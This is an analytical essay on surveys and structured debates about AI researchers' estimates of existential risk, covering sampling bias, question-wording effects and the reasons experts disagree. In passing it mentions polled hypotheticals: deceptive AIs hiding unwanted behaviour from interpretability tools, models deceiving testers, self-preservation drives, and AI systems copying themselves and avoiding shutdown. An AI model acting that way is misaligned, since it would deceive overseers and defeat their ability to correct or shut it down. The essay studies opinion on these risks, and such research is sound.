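One commenter who started the survey but gave up said it was long and full of compulsory questions of little interest. The commenter expected that busy and senior researchers had also given up, leaving a sample of junior people, many of them not fully employed in the field. The commenter also thought an unfamiliar for-profit company was unlikely to get candid answers. The commenter called all this speculation, and said such a group was useful to survey but not what people picture when they hear "alignment researcher".

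AE Studio responded that participants came from some two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. About 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The survey took around 15 minutes, so the $40 donation per respondent was equivalent to about $160 an hour.

The answer rebuts the suggestion that the respondents were mostly hobbyists. The donations also support it: AE Studio defined an eligible respondent as a researcher with current grant funding, and the $3,720 it gave away corresponds to 93 of them. This is less useful for judging seniority. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. An organisation appears on the list if a single employee replied, and Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers of alignment researchers, does not appear. The 18% who said they led or helped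 to lead an alignment organisation, around 22 people, must include founders of some very small ones. The survey, which predates most of today's AI systems, is decent evidence about young, funded researchers who read LessWrong, but weaker evidence about senior staff at the big companies.

### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers surveyed attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who consented, all collected in February 2026.

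One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question wasn't specific to AI, and one respondent put most of the probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad.

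The median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI meaning AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The answers about priorities surprised the organisers. When asked where the community should put more or less effort, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more on the danger of people using AI to seize power. The average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned very slightly towards less effort, mostly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Respondents were judging where extra resources would do most good, so these answers don't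 mean they thought alignment was solved. In memos written for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some wrote that it could be solvable and that training had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models, while others wrote that current models are already misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable ones.

The organisers described their respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety and existential risk. One critic commenting on the results objected that the invitations favoured a single cluster of like-minded people, many of them linked to effective altruism and to two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic estimated that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The reading list had featured memos by prominent members arguing for more work on AI-enabled power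 grabs, and the poll then found that attendees wanted more such work. The critic called this an echo chamber and said its output would be presented to readers as the view of the field's leaders.

A second commenter listed five clusters that care about existential risk and don't fit that description:

- MIRI and people close to it
- the campaign for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning
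- researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- Anthropic, whose staff tend to be more positive about racing to build AI

This commenter also doubted that a meeting of this size could consist of leaders, and thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each cluster. One attendee thought that two or three of the five clusters were decently represented.

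The organisers agreed that the invitations favoured people with this outlook, but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. They disputed the influence of the reading list. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and the memos on power grabs got many votes. They also thought many people had probably completed the survey before reading any memos or seeing the full agenda. Their own main conclusion was that leaders hold a wide range of views.

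The timing is a good defence if it's correct, but the organisers did not have full data on it. The reading list could mostly have affected the results on priorities, since a few memos about power grabs are unlikely to have changed anyone's estimate of extinction by much. The choice of who to invite matters more for the 25% figure. Adding people from MIRI and the pause campaign would probably have raised it, and adding academics would probably have lowered it, so the net effect could be in either direction, though the spread would almost certainly have been wider. The organisers did not report how many people attended or how many withheld consent, so nobody can calculate even worst-case bounds for nonresponse among attendees.

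### The community polls of June and July 2026

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, used a looser format. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put a handful of statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 June, including "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) followed on 30 July, after a panel of 14 people, which it described as alignment researchers, had answered privately.

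CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* gives the results of the July round. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 per statement, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Two results concern alignment in general. Among readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was nearly neutral on average (+0.4). Readers also agreed (89%) that compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes, a statement the panel did not see.

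Most of the other published results concern animals, digital minds and "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Readers tended to disagree that extra work on s-risks is more important than extra work on existential risks (−1.2), while the panel tended to agree (+1.2). Only 3 of 73 readers agreed that research on s-risks was on track.

The panel is a poor guide to what alignment researchers think. A commenter counted about five of its 14 members who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more who focus on suffering. The commenter doubted that anyone would estimate that close to half of all alignment researchers do such work. CaML accepted the point and now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, but the LessWrong copy of CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* lists the same 14 names without that description. The panel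 is also small. Even if CaML had chosen it at random, the margin of error on the +1.2 result would be nearly two points, so the true value could be negative.

A more basic complaint from respondents was that they couldn't tell what they were voting on. Vasco Grilo, who commented on the July round, wanted to take part but did not know how to answer, because Grilo's answers could run from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the statements meant. "Post-AGI" might describe the present or a time that never comes, depending on the definition. "Benchmarks will become useless" might mean 90% of benchmarks or 99.9% of them, now or at some later date. Another voter changed an answer considerably after a comment made clear what the organisers had meant. A third called a statement about whether misaligned models are only "role-playing" meaningless.

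The organisers deliberately left some terms vague. In June, a voter pointed out that people use "AI alignment" for anything from a sophisticated unsolved problem in decision theory to an AI that acts like a well-meaning person. Brazilek and colleagues replied that "robust alignment" was vague so that each voter could apply their own view of how hard alignment is. But two voters can then cast the same vote about different things. Woodward, replying to Grilo, thought more precise statements might discourage people from answering.

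The scale has a similar problem. CaML told voters that their percentage of agreement should be how probable they think the statement is, so a vote in the middle might come from an expert who has concluded that the chance is 50% or from someone with no idea. CaML acknowledges that it can't separate the two. The polls seem most useful for starting arguments and revealing disagreements, which is the purpose their organisers emphasised.

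### How specialists compare with other AI researchers

Four of the surveys discussed so far produced estimates of catastrophe that can be put side by side, with some care.

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
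| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5–10% | 14–19% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Bensinger's question covers futures in which nobody dies, and the Summit's covers nuclear war and pandemics. There were also five years of AI progress between the first survey and the last.

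But the gap is probably too large for differences in the questions to explain fully, and a few extreme answers don't account for it. Roughly 45% of the AI Impacts respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 91% in Bensinger's poll (39 of the 43 who gave a single number) and at least three-quarters at the Summit.

### Do specialists know more, or do worried people become specialists?

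People who work on AI safety have read arguments and experimental results that a computer vision researcher may never have seen. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that research on alignment and catastrophic risk often meets with scepticism, even from experts. If the sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't studied the subject, specialists' higher estimates of it deserve more weight.

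Alternatively, people may enter the field because they are already worried. Few people build a career around a danger they consider negligible, so a survey of specialists may largely measure the opinions that led them into the field. The Summit's organisers made the same point about their own sample. AE Studio's respondents scored well above the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, and Berg and colleagues suggest that this temperament may be part of what draws people to AI safety.

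A rough calculation shows that selection could produce the gap on its own. Suppose that 45% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, in line with the AI Impacts results, and that these worried researchers are *r* times as likely as the rest to become safety specialists. If nobody's opinion changes after that, then

share of specialists who are worried = 0.45*r* / (0.45*r* + 0.55)

The share reaches 91%, the figure in Bensinger's poll, when *r* is about 12. That value seems quite possible for a choice of career. Adjusting for the differences between the questions would probably lower *r*.

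Some evidence also counts against the idea that knowledge explains most of the gap. Specialists' answers ranged from 2% to 98% in 2021 and from 5% to 95% in 2026. If expertise led people to the right number, their answers should be closer together. Hearing the case for concern doesn't reliably persuade other researchers, either. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that participants were split on whether the argument for an alignment problem is valid. Some objected that ordinary AI development would solve such problems, or that testing would catch them before release. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines were also not much more worried than the rest. However, an interview or a strong interest is not equivalent to years of work on the subject.

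If people join the field because they accept an argument, the fact that nearly everyone in the field accepts it is little extra evidence that the argument is correct. This selection wouldn't show that specialists are wrong. Someone may enter the field because they examined the arguments carefully and found them sound, and their worry would then come from the same study as their knowledge.

Separating the explanations would require recording people's opinions before they enter the field. Training programmes could do this by asking applicants about risk. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, had answers about research interests from 719 applicants to two of its programmes in 2024 and early 2025, so adding a question would be easy. If successful applicants already put the risk at 25% or 30% when they applied, selection would explain most of the gap. If their estimates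 started near 5% or 10% and rose over the next few years, while those of rejected applicants of similar ability did not, working in the field would have changed their minds.

A rise of that kind could still come from people fitting in with new colleagues. In written comments to AE Studio, respondents described the alignment community as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers. Survey organizers could check for this by asking specialists and other AI researchers to predict the results of upcoming alignment experiments, such as how often a new model will deceive its testers. If the specialists predicted better, that would suggest they have real knowledge, though it wouldn't prove they can also judge the odds of extinction.

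An experiment could avoid the problem of career choice. A research team could pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend a month studying the best arguments from both sides, test how well the participants understood those arguments, and compare their estimates with those of a control group. Polling people who have left the field would also help, because polls of specialists exclude a researcher who studies alignment for three years, decides that the problem is manageable and moves to another field. Bensinger included people who had recently left OpenAI, but many of them may still have been working on AI safety.

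## How question wording changes the answers

When two surveys ask different people different questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their answers comes from the wording. A survey team can measure the effect of wording by showing different versions of a question to random subsets of one sample. The subsets should have similar opinions on average, so a gap too large for chance must come from the wording. AI Impacts has run such tests in its surveys, and the effects range from none to a shift of several decades in forecast dates.

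### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect concerns when machines will be able to do all human work. AI Impacts asked about this in two versions, and in 2023 the year with a 50% chance was 2047 for every *task* but 2116 for every *occupation*. That is a gap of 69 years, and earlier surveys also found large gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. The 2023 gap was only 10 years when respondents gave the dates with a 10% chance, which were 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations.

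An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task. Resistance from employers or regulators can't explain why the forecasts for occupations were later, at least if respondents followed the instructions. Both versions of the question told them to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

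*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that the team doesn't know why the two versions got different answers, but points out two differences between them. First, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a world war could leave it out of that forecast and include it in the other. Second, before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a hard case in mind. A respondent asked about "every task" may picture a very capable machine without considering whether it could do a difficult job such as midwifery.

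The lead-up seems the more likely cause, because a disruption would have to be very probable to add 69 years. Some people also argue that the gap is reasonable because doing a job takes more than doing each of its tasks separately.

The team estimated the date a third way, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it and extrapolating from their answers. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This gives the earlier date some support, although reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them.

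### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The team also varied the form of the answer. It asked half of the respondents how likely a development was within 10, 20 or 40 years, and the other half when the chance of it would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. For machines that can do every task, people who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while people who gave years put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these answers, which point to about 2057 and about 2040.

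One possible reason is that people give a remote-sounding event a low probability whatever year they are asked about, while asking for the year when the probability reaches 50% pushes them to commit to a date. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Some respondents also struggled with the task. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions of this type, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell in later years, which is impossible because the chance that something has been invented by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. The team excluded those answers.

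The 13-year shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023 is smaller than the 17-year difference between formats, but it is probably still real. Both rounds used the same two formats, so any constant effect of format cancels out when the rounds are compared. Even the later of the 2023 figures (34 years) was sooner than the combined figure from 2022 (37 years). Repeated surveys with identical wording can therefore show which way opinion is moving, even when the wording makes any single date unreliable.

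### Four versions of the catastrophe question

The 2023 results for the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, and for the general question about long-run outcomes, were as follows.

| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
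| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General question: "extremely bad" as one of five results that add up to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median for loss of control is twice the median for AI advances in general, which makes the wording effect look bigger than it is. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so most low answers are 5% or 10%. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, and this small difference doubled the median because it crossed 50%. The means differ by about three percentage points. Given the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 means differed in the same direction.

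Loss of control probably gets the higher estimate, even though it is only one route to catastrophe, because the longer wording describes how a catastrophe could happen. When the question mentions only "future AI advances", respondents have to think of a route themselves, and someone who can't think of one quickly will give a low number.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question lowered the mean slightly, as expected, but did not change the median. Either respondents expect most of the danger to come within that time, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

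The general question's mean of only 9% is harder to explain. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that the machines will exist, both of which should raise the estimate. But respondents were dividing 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, so any probability they gave to disaster had to be taken from the other outcomes, whereas each direct question asked for only one probability. The direct questions also came at the end of the survey, after other questions about AI's dangers, which may have affected the answers.

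When asking how much priority society should give to AI safety research, the team showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers.

### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a study that Karger and colleagues published in 2023. According to Williams, who wrote about the project with the institute, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) took part in a forecasting tournament between June and October 2022. The institute also surveyed college graduates, largely from the UK and US, and only these graduates took part in the wording test, not the experts or superforecasters.

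In the first survey, 912 graduates answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower.

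The institute changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Odds make tiny numbers easy to express. Most people who type a percentage use whole numbers, so their smallest answer above zero is 1%, while anyone filling in "1 in X" can make the risk ten times smaller by adding a zero to X. The examples probably mattered as well, because both medians landed near the odds of becoming president. Some graduates may also have misread the scale and written a huge X to express great alarm. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare odds sometimes take the larger X for the larger risk.

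Critics have asked whether the 5% from AI researchers would collapse in the same way. Grace thinks this unlikely and makes several arguments:

- Someone who believes in a tiny risk and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and 5% would be an odd choice.
- Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant something minuscule.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but theirs were similar to other people's or slightly higher.
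- By October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect.

The argument about whole numbers is sound on rounding, but it doesn't cover a respondent who has no number in mind and picks 5% because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100. The argument from higher answers might have seemed just as convincing for the graduates, whose median answer for extinction was also 5% until the institute changed the format. The third argument is better, though people who think a lot about a danger may do so because they already believe in it.

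An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts because most of them already had views. That seems right, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 5% into well under 1%. A survey team could test this cheaply by dividing AI researchers at random into four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds with common or rare examples. Until someone does this, the 5% is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk when asked for a percentage, but it gives little reason to prefer 5% to, say, 0.5%.

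### A share of votes reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead when survey results are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys more than 300 experts about AI every month. In its first survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists who would choose that scenario.

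Two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, partly because the words "best match" were missing. Panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described still had to treat "slow" as the nearest fit. The institute quickly agreed to add the qualification.

The other problem is that a share of a panel is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 10% will pick "rapid" anyway. Then

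expected share = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

An expert would answer 26% to get the best score under the institute's rules, which penalised the square of the error, but 10% to give the single most likely result. Readers of the report thought they were getting a third figure, 20%.

The panellists may not have noticed the distinction either. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of probabilities and predicted votes, and no one can now separate them.

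The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the votes will be easy to count, so the institute can score the forecasts. It also argued that the error affected one question out of 18 and left the main findings intact, and the critic who wrote the fullest account agreed that the rest of the report stood. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic suggested asking experts in future for both their own probability and the vote they expect.

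### One top worry and a 5% chance

When asked for their greatest worry in the UCL survey, 3.4% of researchers named existential risk. That share does not conflict with the AI Impacts median of 5%, which is the probability that the middle respondent gave.

If every researcher put the risk of extinction at 5% but worried more about criminals using AI, which is already happening, 0% would name existential risk in answer to the UCL question, and the median answer to the AI Impacts question would be 5%. If instead 3% of researchers expected extinction and the rest ruled it out, the UCL figure would be 3% and the AI Impacts median would be zero. Almost any share of researchers naming existential risk as their top worry is compatible with almost any median estimate of that risk.

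The UCL question was also open, so respondents wrote whatever came to mind. In a closed question, people react to items on a list, and far more of them express concern. When AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. In the UCL survey, 8.8% named misinformation as their top worry. For each of the AI Impacts scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, more than 30% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern. Only 4.0% of the UCL answers were about alignment and control.

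Those two surveys reached different people, but a similar pattern appears within the UCL survey's single sample. When its respondents ticked harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among the three most common choices, along with disinformation and cybercrime. When they had to name one worry in their own words, 4.0% wrote about privacy and 1.1% about training data. Researchers apparently recognise many harms that they wouldn't put first. It is therefore hard to tell from a low figure on the open question how many of them take a risk seriously, or from a high figure on a list how much they think about it.

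### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Some researchers object on principle to being asked for extinction probabilities. Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that many of its questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist. Dietterich thought almost any result from such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion, and doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

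O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking for a probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. Their point about uncertainty draws on an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed.

Grace replies that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, and a survey can show that it's false even if the forecasts are poor. Governments also have to guess, because a decision to regulate AI strictly or leave it alone depends on an estimate of the dangers, even an unwritten one. Grace adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

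Dietterich is right that the survey's general question assumes the machines will exist, and a researcher who doubts this would give a lower unconditional estimate. But the direct questions don't assume this, and their medians were as high or higher. Van Erven's complaint that the question names no mechanism is fair, but the version that came closest to naming one, loss of control, produced higher estimates. More detail might therefore have made the results look more alarming.

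The critics have better support in the mean estimate, which fell from about 16% to 9% when catastrophe was listed beside four other outcomes. This suggests that some people give a higher number when extinction is the only outcome they are asked about. The headline median was 5% in both formats. The AI Impacts data are public, so anyone could also compare the extinction estimates of respondents who rated everyday risks first with those of everyone else. A clear difference would show that the surrounding questions influence the estimate.

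The objection that probabilities hide the diversity of researchers' views applies mostly to how the results are reported. In the same survey, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, which a headline about "5%" doesn't show. The UCL question also leaves out information, because a researcher who puts extinction at 20% but worries most about jobs is counted only as worried about jobs.

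### One question on alignment in three wordings

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether researchers expect alignment to work for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Here are three ways to ask.

1. *If anyone builds superintelligence, what is the probability that the first such system will reliably pursue what its developers intend?*
2. *Suppose the developers of the first superintelligence used only the alignment methods that exist today. What is the probability that the system would reliably pursue what they intend?*
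3. *What one thing, if any, most worries you about superintelligence?*

Answers to Question 1 are forecasts that depend on how good alignment methods become, how much time researchers have, and whether the leading company uses what they discover. The median answer could rise just because respondents had come to expect superintelligence later, and so could agreement with AE Studio's "on track" statement.

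Question 2 leaves out the timing and the company's choices, and measures confidence in current methods. Someone who expects a lot of progress could reasonably answer 70% to the first question and 5% to this one. A rise in the answers to Question 2 would be better evidence that researchers think the methods have improved. "Reliably" still needs a definition, since one respondent may allow a serious failure once a year and another may allow none. The pollster could give a random half of the sample an exact standard and see whether the answers change.

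Question 3 measures what is on people's minds. It doesn't mention alignment, so it avoids suggesting the answer, and "if any" lets people say that nothing worries them. But the share who name misalignment could fall because people had become more afraid of war or AI-assisted fraud, even if nobody thought alignment had become easier.

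## Interviews and structured debates on why researchers disagree

Even a perfectly worded survey question can't show why one researcher puts the risk from AI at 1% and another at 30%. They may disagree about what AI can do now, what will happen next, which outcomes count as a catastrophe, or how much those outcomes matter. New evidence could resolve disagreements about facts, and shared definitions those about words, but neither would help much with differences in values.

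Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In the September 2026 version, they identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companionship. Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They differ on how fast AI will improve and on whether people could recover from a failure.

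Podcast guests aren't a sample of AI researchers, and they often leave premises unstated. The models had to fill in at least one premise for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection, and value judgements were the most likely to be missing. Asking researchers directly avoids some of this guesswork.

### Two pictures of AI

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. The survey was part of a summer fellowship in Cambridge, probably in 2024, since one of the texts it used came out that June. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

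The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" worldviews. People who thought future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

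They are clusters of beliefs, though, and the paper doesn't count how many people held each set. Many respondents probably held some of both. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, industry respondents leaned towards agreeing both that AIs will be tools without goals (3.50) and that self-preservation drives will emerge (3.36). Academics leaned slightly towards agreeing with both.

Most respondents (78%, or 77% in the detailed results) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, like the similar pair of answers in the AI Impacts survey. Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind, so the 78% did not necessarily agree on which risks should concern researchers. One respondent complained that people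 think only of rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. But in the results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Respondents who knew the safety terms less well tended to be less concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

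The data only weakly support this explanation. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A few safety researchers may have produced most of that correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed much more strongly than others with the statement that the risks are overstated (1.57, against 3.13 for the whole sample). If those seven were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than average, and familiarity had nothing to do with concern among the other 80 or so respondents, the correlation would still be about −0.17. The seven may also have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried.

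People can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what "instrumental convergence" means. Specialised terms are often obscure even within a field. For example, 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic in machine learning courses. A sceptic could also use the argument from unfamiliarity against the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and say that their worry comes from not knowing how AI works.

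The survey included a small experiment to test whether reading a short text changed respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, such as a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment or, as a baseline, a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the changes were not statistically significant. But the reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

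### Eight weeks of argument

A study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to consider each other's arguments. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Critics suspected that participants hadn't engaged enough with one another, or that the tournament lacked people who could make a good case for concern.

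The follow-up ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned group.

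Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe". The term covered extinction, as well as any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

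| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years, including big falls in population or well-being | 30% | 40% |
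| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in the first two rows overstate the debate's effect. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI, at a time when governments were starting to react to GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability to futures in which AI takes over without causing what the study defined as a catastrophe, so that participant may have been no less worried than before.

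Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. This is better evidence than the survey offers on whether sceptics are simply unaware of the case for concern, and it suggests many would stay sceptical after learning it. But superforecasters are not AI researchers, and the institute had picked people who already disagreed strongly. Small shifts in belief are also common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects in other fields said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

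The two groups agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far exceed humans at everything relevant, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group thought more about the species that died out after humans arrived. Different values seem to explain little of the disagreement, because several sceptics considered a 1% risk alarmingly high. One thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

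### What evidence would move them

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-term risk. A crux can be very informative and still be expected to change little, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate already averages over both results:

P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

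Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose estimate is 25%. This participant thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, so sceptics' small expected changes don't show that they are closed-minded.

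One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, and the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. But knowing the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

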